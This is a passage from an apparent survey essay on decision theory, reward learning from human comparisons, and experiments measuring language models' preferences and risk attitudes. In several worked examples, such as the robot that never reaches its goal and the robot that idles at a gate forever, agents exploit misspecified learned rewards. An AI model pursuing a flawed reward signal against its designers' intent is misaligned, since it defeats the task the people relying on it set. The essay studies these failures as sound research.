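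A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay agrees that tying preferences to physics is a real problem, but finds the proposed solution incomplete because Jeffrey and Bolker don't say what language the propositions belong to or how desirabilities should change as a person learns. The reviewer also thinks that infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that changes how expectations work, can deal with the problem while keeping a utility function.

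According to the review, Demski's button example works because the probabilities in it are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can calculate to any desired accuracy. The expected utility is then as hard to calculate as the utility function was.

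His case is stronger on how much detail a description must include before someone can value it. A policymaker can value "the minimum wage is $15 and no jobs are lost" without deciding every other fact about the universe, and it is hard to see why rationality should require her to. She can also assign utilities to a coarse list of worlds, as Savage did with small worlds, but then she needs a way to proceed when the list turns out to be too coarse.

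### Effects that nobody can weigh

A minimum wage law changes where people work, and so whom they meet and which children are born. Those children will affect others for centuries, and the total effect may be far larger than the effects economists can forecast. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that this leaves people clueless about which actions have the best consequences, a serious problem for moral theories that judge actions by them.

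One answer is that the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. The rise might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might leaving the wage alone, and nobody has any reason to think either more likely. An equal chance of gaining or losing a million units of utility adds nothing to expected utility.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this answer in 2016 for what she called simple cluelessness, but not for complex cluelessness, where people have reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. For example, a higher minimum wage may speed up automation, which could make later generations richer or concentrate wealth among a few people. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so their probabilities need not be equal.

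Suppose the foreseeable effects of the rise are worth 4 more than doing nothing, and the effect through automation is either +1,000 or −1,000. If p is the probability that it is good, the total advantage of the rise is

4 + 1,000·(2p − 1)

The rise is better exactly when p is above 0.498. Someone who insists on a precise probability can always choose, but her choice may depend on a difference of a few thousandths that no evidence supports.

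If she instead allows every p from 0.49 to 0.51, the advantage lies anywhere between −16 and 24. Under Bewley's rule, she prefers an action only if it is better on every distribution, so she has no preference here. Under the maxmin rule, her preference depends on which action we treat as having a known value. If doing nothing has a known value of 0, the worst case for the rise is −16, so she prefers doing nothing. But we could equally give the rise a known value of 4 and count the long-run effects as gains or losses from *not* raising the wage. The differences between the actions are the same, but the worst case for doing nothing is now −20, so she prefers the rise. The long-run future is unknown whichever action she takes, so treating either one as the safe option is arbitrary.

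Jeffrey's theory lets her give "the minimum wage is $15" a desirability without listing the long-run effects, which would be impossible. But that number still has to average over those effects, and she has no better basis for it than she had for p.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A policymaker may also fail to think of automation. This is *unawareness*, in which a possibility is missing from her vocabulary. It differs from cluelessness, in which she can describe the possibilities but can't weigh them. If she adds "employers automate" to the original three statements, the eight worlds become sixteen, and her selection function no longer determines which of the new worlds the rise leads to.

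In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called *reverse Bayesianism* for people who discover new possibilities. The person keeps the ratios between her old probabilities and scales them down to make room for the new one. If she gave "no job losses" 75% and "job losses" 25%, and now gives 20% to a third result she had never considered, the old probabilities fall to 60% and 20%. The rule doesn't determine the new result's 20%. Keeping the ratios can also be a mistake, because learning that machines could replace workers may be a good reason to think ordinary job losses more likely too.

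Other proposals concern what she should do before the discovery. Blume and colleagues mention one by Ghirardato, in which an act can lead to a set of outcomes in each state instead of a single one. They also describe work by Kreps and by Dekel and others that starts from preferences among menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. A policymaker who can't list what might go wrong may still prefer a law that lets her revise the wage next year to one that fixes it for ten years. Given enough preferences of this kind, one can construct a set of possible later preferences that explains how much she values flexibility. She has to judge how much being able to change her mind is worth to her, without having to name the events that would change it.

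## Reward functions learned from comparisons

People who can't describe everything they want from an action can often say which of two results they prefer. Machine-learning researchers use such comparisons to train programs. A person looks at pairs of recorded behaviours and picks the better one in each. A program then infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and a second program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Companies train language models with a version of this method.

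Suppose we want to train a delivery robot. At each step it starts in a situation s, such as a place on the map, takes an action a, ends up in a situation s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). (Researchers call s a "state", meaning a momentary situation rather than a state in Savage's sense.) A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of situations and actions. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps from the start multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

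A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the environment has a probability τ for each situation an action might lead to. Multiplying them gives the probability of a trajectory:

P(s₀)·π(a₀ | s₀)·τ(s₁ | s₀, a₀)·π(a₁ | s₁)·τ(s₂ | s₁, a₁)· …

Trajectories are outcomes, and choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over them. The usual aim is the policy with the highest expected return. But the reward function is learned from a person's comparisons of single trajectories, which are sure outcomes.

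### One ranking, two best policies

The robot can take a long route, on which the parcel always arrives late, or a shortcut along a canal, on which the parcel has a 50% chance of arriving early and a 50% chance of being lost in the water. Here are two possible reward functions.

| | Return if lost | Return if late | Return if early | Expected return of the shortcut | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
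| First reward function | 0 | 4 | 10 | 5 | Shortcut |
| Second reward function | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 | Long route |

Both reward functions rank early above late and late above lost, so the comparisons of a person who never makes a mistake fit both, however often we ask. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used an example of this kind in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* to prove that error-free comparisons of total reward can leave the best policy undetermined. We could tell the two reward functions apart by asking the person to compare the long route with the shortcut before anyone knows how the shortcut will turn out.

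Researchers still sometimes test learned reward functions in a way that misses this difference. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) scores a learned reward function by how closely its ranking of 500 trajectories matches the true ranking. The rankings from the two functions in the table would match perfectly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) also defines a ranking of distributions over trajectories by expected return, and comparing those rankings would tell the two functions apart.

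### What each kind of comparison determines

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to what the robot should do. In *potential shaping*, we pick a number Φ(s) for each situation and replace R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, we might reward the robot for getting closer to the address and take the reward back if it moves away. Over a trajectory, the additions are

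γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the next negative one, so in the long run only −Φ(s₀) is left. The returns of all trajectories from the same starting point change by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ has the same value k at every starting point, all returns fall by k.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward function would be undetectable even with unlimited data. Their results for complete trajectories follow.

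| Data | Changes the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| The exact return of each trajectory | Potential shaping with k = 0 |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Potential shaping with any k |
| Comparisons of lotteries over trajectories | Potential shaping with any k, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectories | All of these, and in some environments more |

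None of the data determines the rewards for steps that can never happen. The result for lotteries is von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result, restated for rewards instead of returns. Comparisons of lotteries are enough to find the best policy, because the reward changes they can't detect don't affect which policy is best. They are also enough in a new environment with the same discount factor, as long as every step that can happen there could also happen in the old one.

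Watching someone act gives less information than comparisons do. At best it reveals each action's average reward over the situations it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if those probabilities change, a reward function learned this way may be completely wrong about every action affected by the change.

Error-free comparisons are more informative in some environments than in the canal example, because returns are sums of rewards. Suppose a person would rather the robot bump into three kerbs than break a parcel, but would rather it break a parcel than bump into four. Ignoring discounting, the penalty for breaking a parcel is then between three and four times the penalty for a bump. Skalse and colleagues show that when people can compare pieces of trajectories, error-free answers determine all the rewards up to scale in some environments, but in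 others determine little more than the order of the rewards and which are zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the additive structure of returns by describing imaginary trajectories with a few totals, such as the number of critically ill patients and the severity of a lockdown. Each answer then rules out some of the possible weights on these totals.

Like Suppes's swaps of appliances, this method works only if values are additive. Like the choices between whole lives, it can't show how the person feels about risk, so the sum may be the wrong quantity to average when results are uncertain.

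### How mistakes can carry information

Most researchers assume that people make mistakes, and that they make fewer when the difference in return is large. In the *Boltzmann* model, a person picks trajectory A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β[G(A) − G(B)]))

where G is the return and β measures how consistent she is. The logarithm of the odds that she picks A is then β·[G(A) − G(B)]. With β = 0.2, the two reward functions predict different answers.

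| Comparison | Returns 0, 4 and 10 | Returns 0, 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks late over lost | 69% | 77% |
| Picks early over late | 77% | 69% |
| Picks early over lost | 88% | 88% |

An error-free person would always pick the better trajectory, so her choices would reveal only how she ranks the trajectories. Noisy comparisons can reveal more. If we know β, they also reveal the scale of the returns, which comparisons of lotteries don't.

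As Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends on the exact form of the noise. If a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten whatever the difference in return, we cannot infer the size of that difference from her mistakes. The Boltzmann model for pairs, also called the *Bradley–Terry* model, requires the log odds for early over lost to equal the sum of the log odds for early over late and for late over lost. Savage's boy, who wavered between the pony and either bicycle but never between the two bicycles, breaks this rule. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) works out which patterns of choice the model can represent. The variation may also come from differences between people. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that when developers pool answers from many people, they treat disagreement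 as noise.

Agents can also vary their choices deliberately rather than by mistake. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives axioms for such agents, whose policies include randomness of a similar form. It applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to randomness in the environment and treats the agent's own randomising separately.

The theorem also assumes that we see each comparison enough times to know exactly how often people give each answer. In practice, each pair usually gets one answer. A program can make up for this by giving similar items similar scores, but only where comparisons connect them. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, we can add 100 to every poem's score without changing how well the scores fit the data. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses extra information to estimate strength of preference, has the same limitation. *A Survey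 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) advises against treating a learned reward as a measure of welfare, partly because the data determine it only for the comparisons they cover.

### Weighing one question against another

A developer who chooses between two language models is choosing between lotteries, because she doesn't know what users will ask. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes one model that corrects a dangerous medical error and another that gives slightly better answers to two other questions. The correction is worth 100 and the other improvements are worth 0.2 each, yet the second model wins two of the three comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only which answer is better can always find the best model.

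They don't think the Bradley–Terry model solves the problem. Nearly everyone would pick safe medical advice over dangerous advice, and a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it. Both choices are almost unanimous, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

To fix this, they asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than asking for a choice alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. So the amounts aren't just noise, although we would expect a model trained on amounts to be better at predicting them. The payments were hypothetical, and using them to choose between lotteries assumes that the value of an improvement is proportional to what people would pay for it.

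Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study how much a model trained on comparisons can lose when it can't tell in advance which strategy suits a question. Suppose a direct strategy is worth 1 on nine easy questions and 0 on a hard one, while a careful strategy is worth the same amount on all ten. If that amount is 0.95, the careful strategy has the higher total, 9.5 against 9, but if it is 0.8, the direct strategy does, 9 against 8. The direct strategy wins nine comparisons out of ten either way, so comparisons alone can't distinguish the two cases. With m strategies, Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave the chosen policy worse than the best one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure the typical loss.

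They also report that the problem remains with Bradley–Terry noise if the scores are linear in utility. This doesn't contradict Skalse and colleagues, whose noise depends on differences in return. If a person instead picks A over B with probability u(A)/[u(A) + u(B)], we can double both utilities on one question without changing how often she picks either answer. So we can't tell from her choices how much that question matters compared with the others.

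### Recordings that stop early

People usually compare short clips instead of complete trajectories. Until 2022, nearly all researchers assumed that people judge a clip by its *partial return*, the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues show that, under this assumption, comparisons can fail to determine the best behavior even with noisy answers. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal. Adding 2 to every reward raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But the robot now earns +1 per step, so it maximizes reward by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing comparisons between clips of different lengths. Comparisons of single-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor.

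Partial return is also a doubtful account of how people judge clips. A clip of a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't yet hit has a higher partial return than a clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape, though most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. A foolish gamble then has the same regret whether it wins or loses, so comparing two clips means comparing the lotteries their actions created. They prove that comparisons based on regret determine the best policies even if people make no mistakes. In a simple delivery game, regret also predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

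To judge regret, though, a person must know which action is best. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge connects to the right may prefer a clip in which the robot heads left, towards a dead end. A program designed on the assumption that she knows the map will infer that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

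Marklund and Van Roy instead model her as judging each clip by

(sum of the rewards in the clip) + V(situation at the end)

where V is the reward she expects afterwards. Her aims are in the rewards, and her beliefs affect V. They assume that some reward function represents her ranking of lotteries over endless trajectories, and that she compares clips by imagining how each would continue. She must also think that nothing in a clip permanently changes how often each situation occurs. If so, any rewards and V that fit her comparisons of clips give the correct ranking of lotteries, even if her beliefs about the environment are false.

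In a follow-up, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that if people judge single steps in this way and a program ignores V by assuming partial return, it learns V instead of the rewards. Suppose a robot pays 1 to pass through a gate, earns 100 when it reaches a customer, and needs 100 steps for each round trip. It earns 99 per trip, or 0.99 per step. But the program learns a reward of 5 for being at the gate, because people liked seeing the robot on its way to a customer. Under the learned rewards, staying at the gate earns 5 per step, while making deliveries earns 105 per trip, or 1.05 per step. The robot therefore stays at the gate forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

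### When preferences have a reward function at all

All these methods assume that a reward function exists. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the *reward hypothesis*, which says that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

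They start with a ranking of lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if, from some length onwards, its lottery over histories is always better. If the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history h has a utility u(h). We could call the rise in utility at each step its reward, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to rule this out. Write t·A for a step t followed by a lottery A over what comes next. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires each step t to have a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that the person is always indifferent between

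[1/(1 + γ(t))]·(t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]·B

and the same mixture with A and B swapped. In terms of utility, this means that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same step before two futures therefore multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, we get

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

so u(t) is the reward for step t. Preferences have a reward function of this kind exactly when they satisfy all five axioms, and the rewards are unique up to scale.

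*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the latest step. For example, we might want a program to take different actions in two situations, but not care which action it takes in which situation. Whether an action is good then depends on what the program did before, which breaks the fifth axiom. We can fix this by including the earlier action in the description of the situation, as we described "wet" more finely for the walker with the umbrella.

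The way people discount future rewards can also break the axiom. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. She gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 from the benefits a step after that. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Her ranking of exercising and going home reverses when joining the gym is placed before both, which no γ(t) allows. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, observing people who discount this way can't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy.

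Goals with a strict limit can break the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that the expected safety score isn't negative. Plan A gives 4 trips and a score of 0, plan B gives 10 trips and a score of −1, and plan C gives no trips and a score of 1. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between A and C gives an average of 2 trips, while one between B and C gives an average of 5 trips and a score of 0. Both tosses stay within the limit, so the company prefers the one with B.

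Supporters of the hypothesis could call such goals irrational, but critics can reply that this shows how much the hypothesis leaves out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts it must give up goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats Bowling and colleagues' way of connecting preferences over policies with preferences over histories as one natural choice among several. It also cites 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others on goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

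Other recent work replaces the single reward number with several. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives people four possible answers to each comparison and works out which reward functions would produce the same answers. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom, so an outcome can be so bad that no amount of ordinary reward makup for even a tiny increase in its probability. Each step then has a list of rewards in order of priority, and a lower-priority reward matters only when policies tie on all the higher ones. A delivery robot that puts safety first picks the safest policy and uses the ordinary reward only to choose between equally safe ones. Exact ties are rare outside simple examples, so the robot would have to delay a delivery by an hour if that made an accident even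 one in a billion less likely.

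## Language models choosing between outcomes and gambles

Researchers ask language models which of two outcomes they prefer. A model can answer thousands of these questions, including some about gambles. Researchers can use the model's answers to rank sure outcomes and gambles separately, then check whether a single set of utilities fits both rankings.

### Utilities from repeated answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt offered two outcomes and told the model to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt, and counted the answers. Their main text reports 18 open models and five proprietary ones: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. An appendix lists 28 open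 models, and the largest was Llama 3.1 405B.

To turn the counts into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are ½ and the means differ by 1, the model picks x 84% of the time. As in the Boltzmann model of people's choices, the more evenly the answers divide, the closer together the two outcomes are.

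The fitted utilities predicted new comparisons more accurately for larger models, and circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest. These results are mainly evidence of an ordinal ranking, because the accuracy score measures only whether the utilities predict the more frequent answer.

### A gamble's utility and the average of its outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues then offered the models gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from the model's comparisons, as they had for outcomes, and compared this utility with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes.

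Suppose a model picks $50 over nothing 84% of the time and $100 over $50 69% of the time. If each outcome's utility is normally distributed with a variance of ½, and the mean for nothing is set to 0, the means for $50 and $100 are 1 and 1.5. A coin toss between $100 and nothing should then have a mean utility of 0.75. If the mean estimated from the model's choices about the coin toss is 0.5, it is 0.25 below the expected value.

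The average gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. This was also true for implicit gambles, where the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be close to the average utility of wins by the possible candidates. For these gambles, the correlation between a model's gap and its MMLU score was −0.676. This correlation is a trend across models, so it doesn't measure how closely any one of them follows expected utility.

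A gap doesn't prove that a model violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms either, because utilities based on how often its answers vary may not match the utilities behind its choices among gambles. A small gap is more informative than a large one, because it suggests that the two measures of utility agree. But the model could still consistently depart from expected utility on a few gambles, such as Allais's, without much effect on an average over many.

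Implicit gambles don't state their probabilities, so we have to find them. Suppose that wins by a party's two possible candidates have utilities of 2 and 0 for a model, and that a win by the party has a utility of 1.2. These utilities fit expected utility if the first candidate has a 60% chance of being the winner given that the party wins, but not if the chance is 30%. To measure how far the model departs from expected utility, we need to know which probability its choices reflect.

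One way to learn what probabilities a model assigns to outcomes is to ask it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested such answers without assuming anything about the model's utilities. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability includes all the information about the diagnosis that guides the decision, then the decision shouldn't help predict the true diagnosis once the probability is known. Across four medical settings, the decision did improve predictions, though only a little for the strongest models.

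Mazeika and colleagues also tested 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two final ones, making each starting situation in effect a lottery. In larger models, a starting situation's utility was closer to what its chances of leading to each final situation would imply. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. This is good evidence that the fit didn't come merely from having enough adjustable numbers.

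### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, January 2026) tested the axioms one at a time on models that included small versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.

| Axiom | Test | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Offer the same two options in both orders | The model declines to compare them, or its choice depends on the order |
| Transitivity | Ask for all three comparisons among three options | The answers form a circle |
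| Continuity | Compare $20 with a gamble between $30 and $10 as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100% | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | Compare two options, then mix each with the same third option | The preference reverses |

Tak and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes met requirements of rationality more often when they reasoned, meaning that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. They concluded that models without reasoning often fail even the basic requirements.

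The last two tests are weaker than their names suggest. Their prompts told the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating correctly, whatever its own preferences. In one example from the independence test, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, and both gambles pay $10 otherwise. The first gamble stochastically dominates the second, so anyone following Buchak's rule would also pass. Allais's pairs would be a harder test, because Buchak's rule and expected utility theory can disagree about them.

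The continuity test has a similar problem. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions rule nothing out when there are finitely many options. A model that switches back and forth as the chance of $30 rises violates stochastic dominance rather than continuity. The evidence that reasoning makes models more consistent is sound, but for these two axioms it shows that they more consistently pursue an aim given in the prompt.

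Andrews recommends tests designed for finite sets of choices. In one, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, a model would divide a budget among assets with varying prices that pay out in different states. Echenique and Saito proved exactly when such choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single risk-averse utility function. But many utility functions may fit the same choices, and passing the test wouldn't show that any of them was good.

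### Maximising expected money

Tak and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B choose between sure amounts and gambles without telling it what to aim for. With reasoning turned on, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (July 2026) found a similar pattern in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a study of 20 models and 360 people. They used three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. The prompts either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs. The table shows how strongly choices correlated with those of someone who always maximises expected payoff.

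| Who chose | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 to 1 |
| Conversational models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

The figure for people is probably so low because the researchers picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference between the two groups. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B resembled the reasoning models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct resembled the conversational ones.

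A model that always maximises expected money satisfies all four axioms for gambles over money, with u(x) = x, but this doesn't show that it has cardinal preferences over outcomes that come without numbers. Amounts of money are already numbers, so the model only has to multiply each amount by its probability and add the results. A traveller choosing between holiday draws has to supply the utilities herself, such as the 0.8 for the city.

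Three pairs of gambles are also too few to determine a utility function. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory in which the parameters for risk attitude and probability weighting both equal 1 for a person who maximises expected money. Values of 0.87 for risk attitude and 0.81 for probability weighting fitted GPT-5.1's choices among gambles with stated odds almost perfectly, but they warn against treating these estimates as precise.

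Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that models answering without reasoning were averse to risk. Their paper, dated 28 July 2026, covers twelve models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model chose between portfolios and had to answer with a single letter. The researchers gave a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in per cent, the value

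V = m − β(s² + m²)

where a positive β means aversion to risk. This is the expected utility of the return x if u(x) = x − βx².

All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3. A portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation is better than a safer one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation exactly when β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. Someone who delegated this choice to Qwen3 8B would therefore probably get the riskier portfolio, and someone who used Ministral 3 would get the safer one.

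To check their method, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose with a β of 0.0001 or 0.0045. From its choices on new portfolios, they estimated 0.000087 and 0.00456, so the method can recover a risk attitude of this form when a model has one. The original models might follow a different rule, such as subtracting a penalty for standard deviation, which could produce similar choices but violate the independence axiom. It is unclear whether reasoning would remove the models' aversion to risk, because the studies of reasoning models used different gambles.

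### Option order and wording

These preferences might be artefacts of how the researchers asked. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labelled A, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers interpret the repeated "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the answers over both orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting new comparisons, which supports this interpretation.

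Buchanan and Foster saw the same pattern when they offered identical portfolios under two labels. Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put nearly all the probability on one label. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can distort the measured distance between options that differ. Suppose a model's preference adds 1 to the log odds of the better portfolio, and position adds 2 to the log odds of whichever option comes first. The model picks the better portfolio 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to log odds of 0.45 instead of 1.

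Averaging the percentages therefore preserves the ranking but makes the preference look weaker than it is. Buchanan and Foster average the log odds instead, which gives the correct figure of 1 in this example. Mazeika and colleagues averaged answers, and order effects were weaker in their larger models, so part of the improvement they found in larger models' utilities for gambles could come from more accurate measurement.

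Correcting for position doesn't make the distances stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both original portfolios and measured how much the odds between those two changed, on a scale where 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, while Gemma 4 scored 0.12, meaning the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster call this a failure of "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is a different condition from the independence axiom. Even so, utilities based on choice frequencies can't be trusted as a cardinal scale if they depend this much on which other options are available.

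Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the way they asked the questions mattered by translating them into six other languages, rephrasing them, changing the labels and placing them after long software tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes, which is good evidence that those two models' rankings of outcomes don't depend on one phrasing.

Risk attitudes are more sensitive to the prompt. Ge and colleagues found that conversational models chose differently depending on the order of the gambles, whether they were framed as gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation, while the leading reasoning models changed little. The conversational models also moved much further from maximising expected payoff when they were given past payoffs instead of stated odds. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to pretend to be afraid, it almost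 never gambled, even with reasoning. A risk attitude measured under one prompt may therefore not carry over to another.

### Whether the rankings drive behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

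The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each comparison paired an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

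| Difference between the prompts | How often the first entry won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so it is consistent with no effect. Given the other rows, the models could probably write better, and the judges could probably notice. Larger differences in utility had no greater effect, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help.

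The promised outcome is really part of a gamble, because a better entry only raises the chance of winning. If extra effort raises that chance by d, its expected benefit is

d·[u(outcome) − u(no outcome)]

A model could rank the outcome highly and still write no better if nothing in its processing connected the quality of its entry with the chance of winning. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the one Zhou and Ackerman favour, that the rankings don't motivate the model. On either explanation, we can't use a model's answers about which outcome it prefers to predict how hard it will work.

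The rankings may predict other behaviour better. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models gave their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, though such questions are still close to asking for a preference. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and others in which models' advice about donations followed their preferences, but the preferences had mixed or no effect on task performance.
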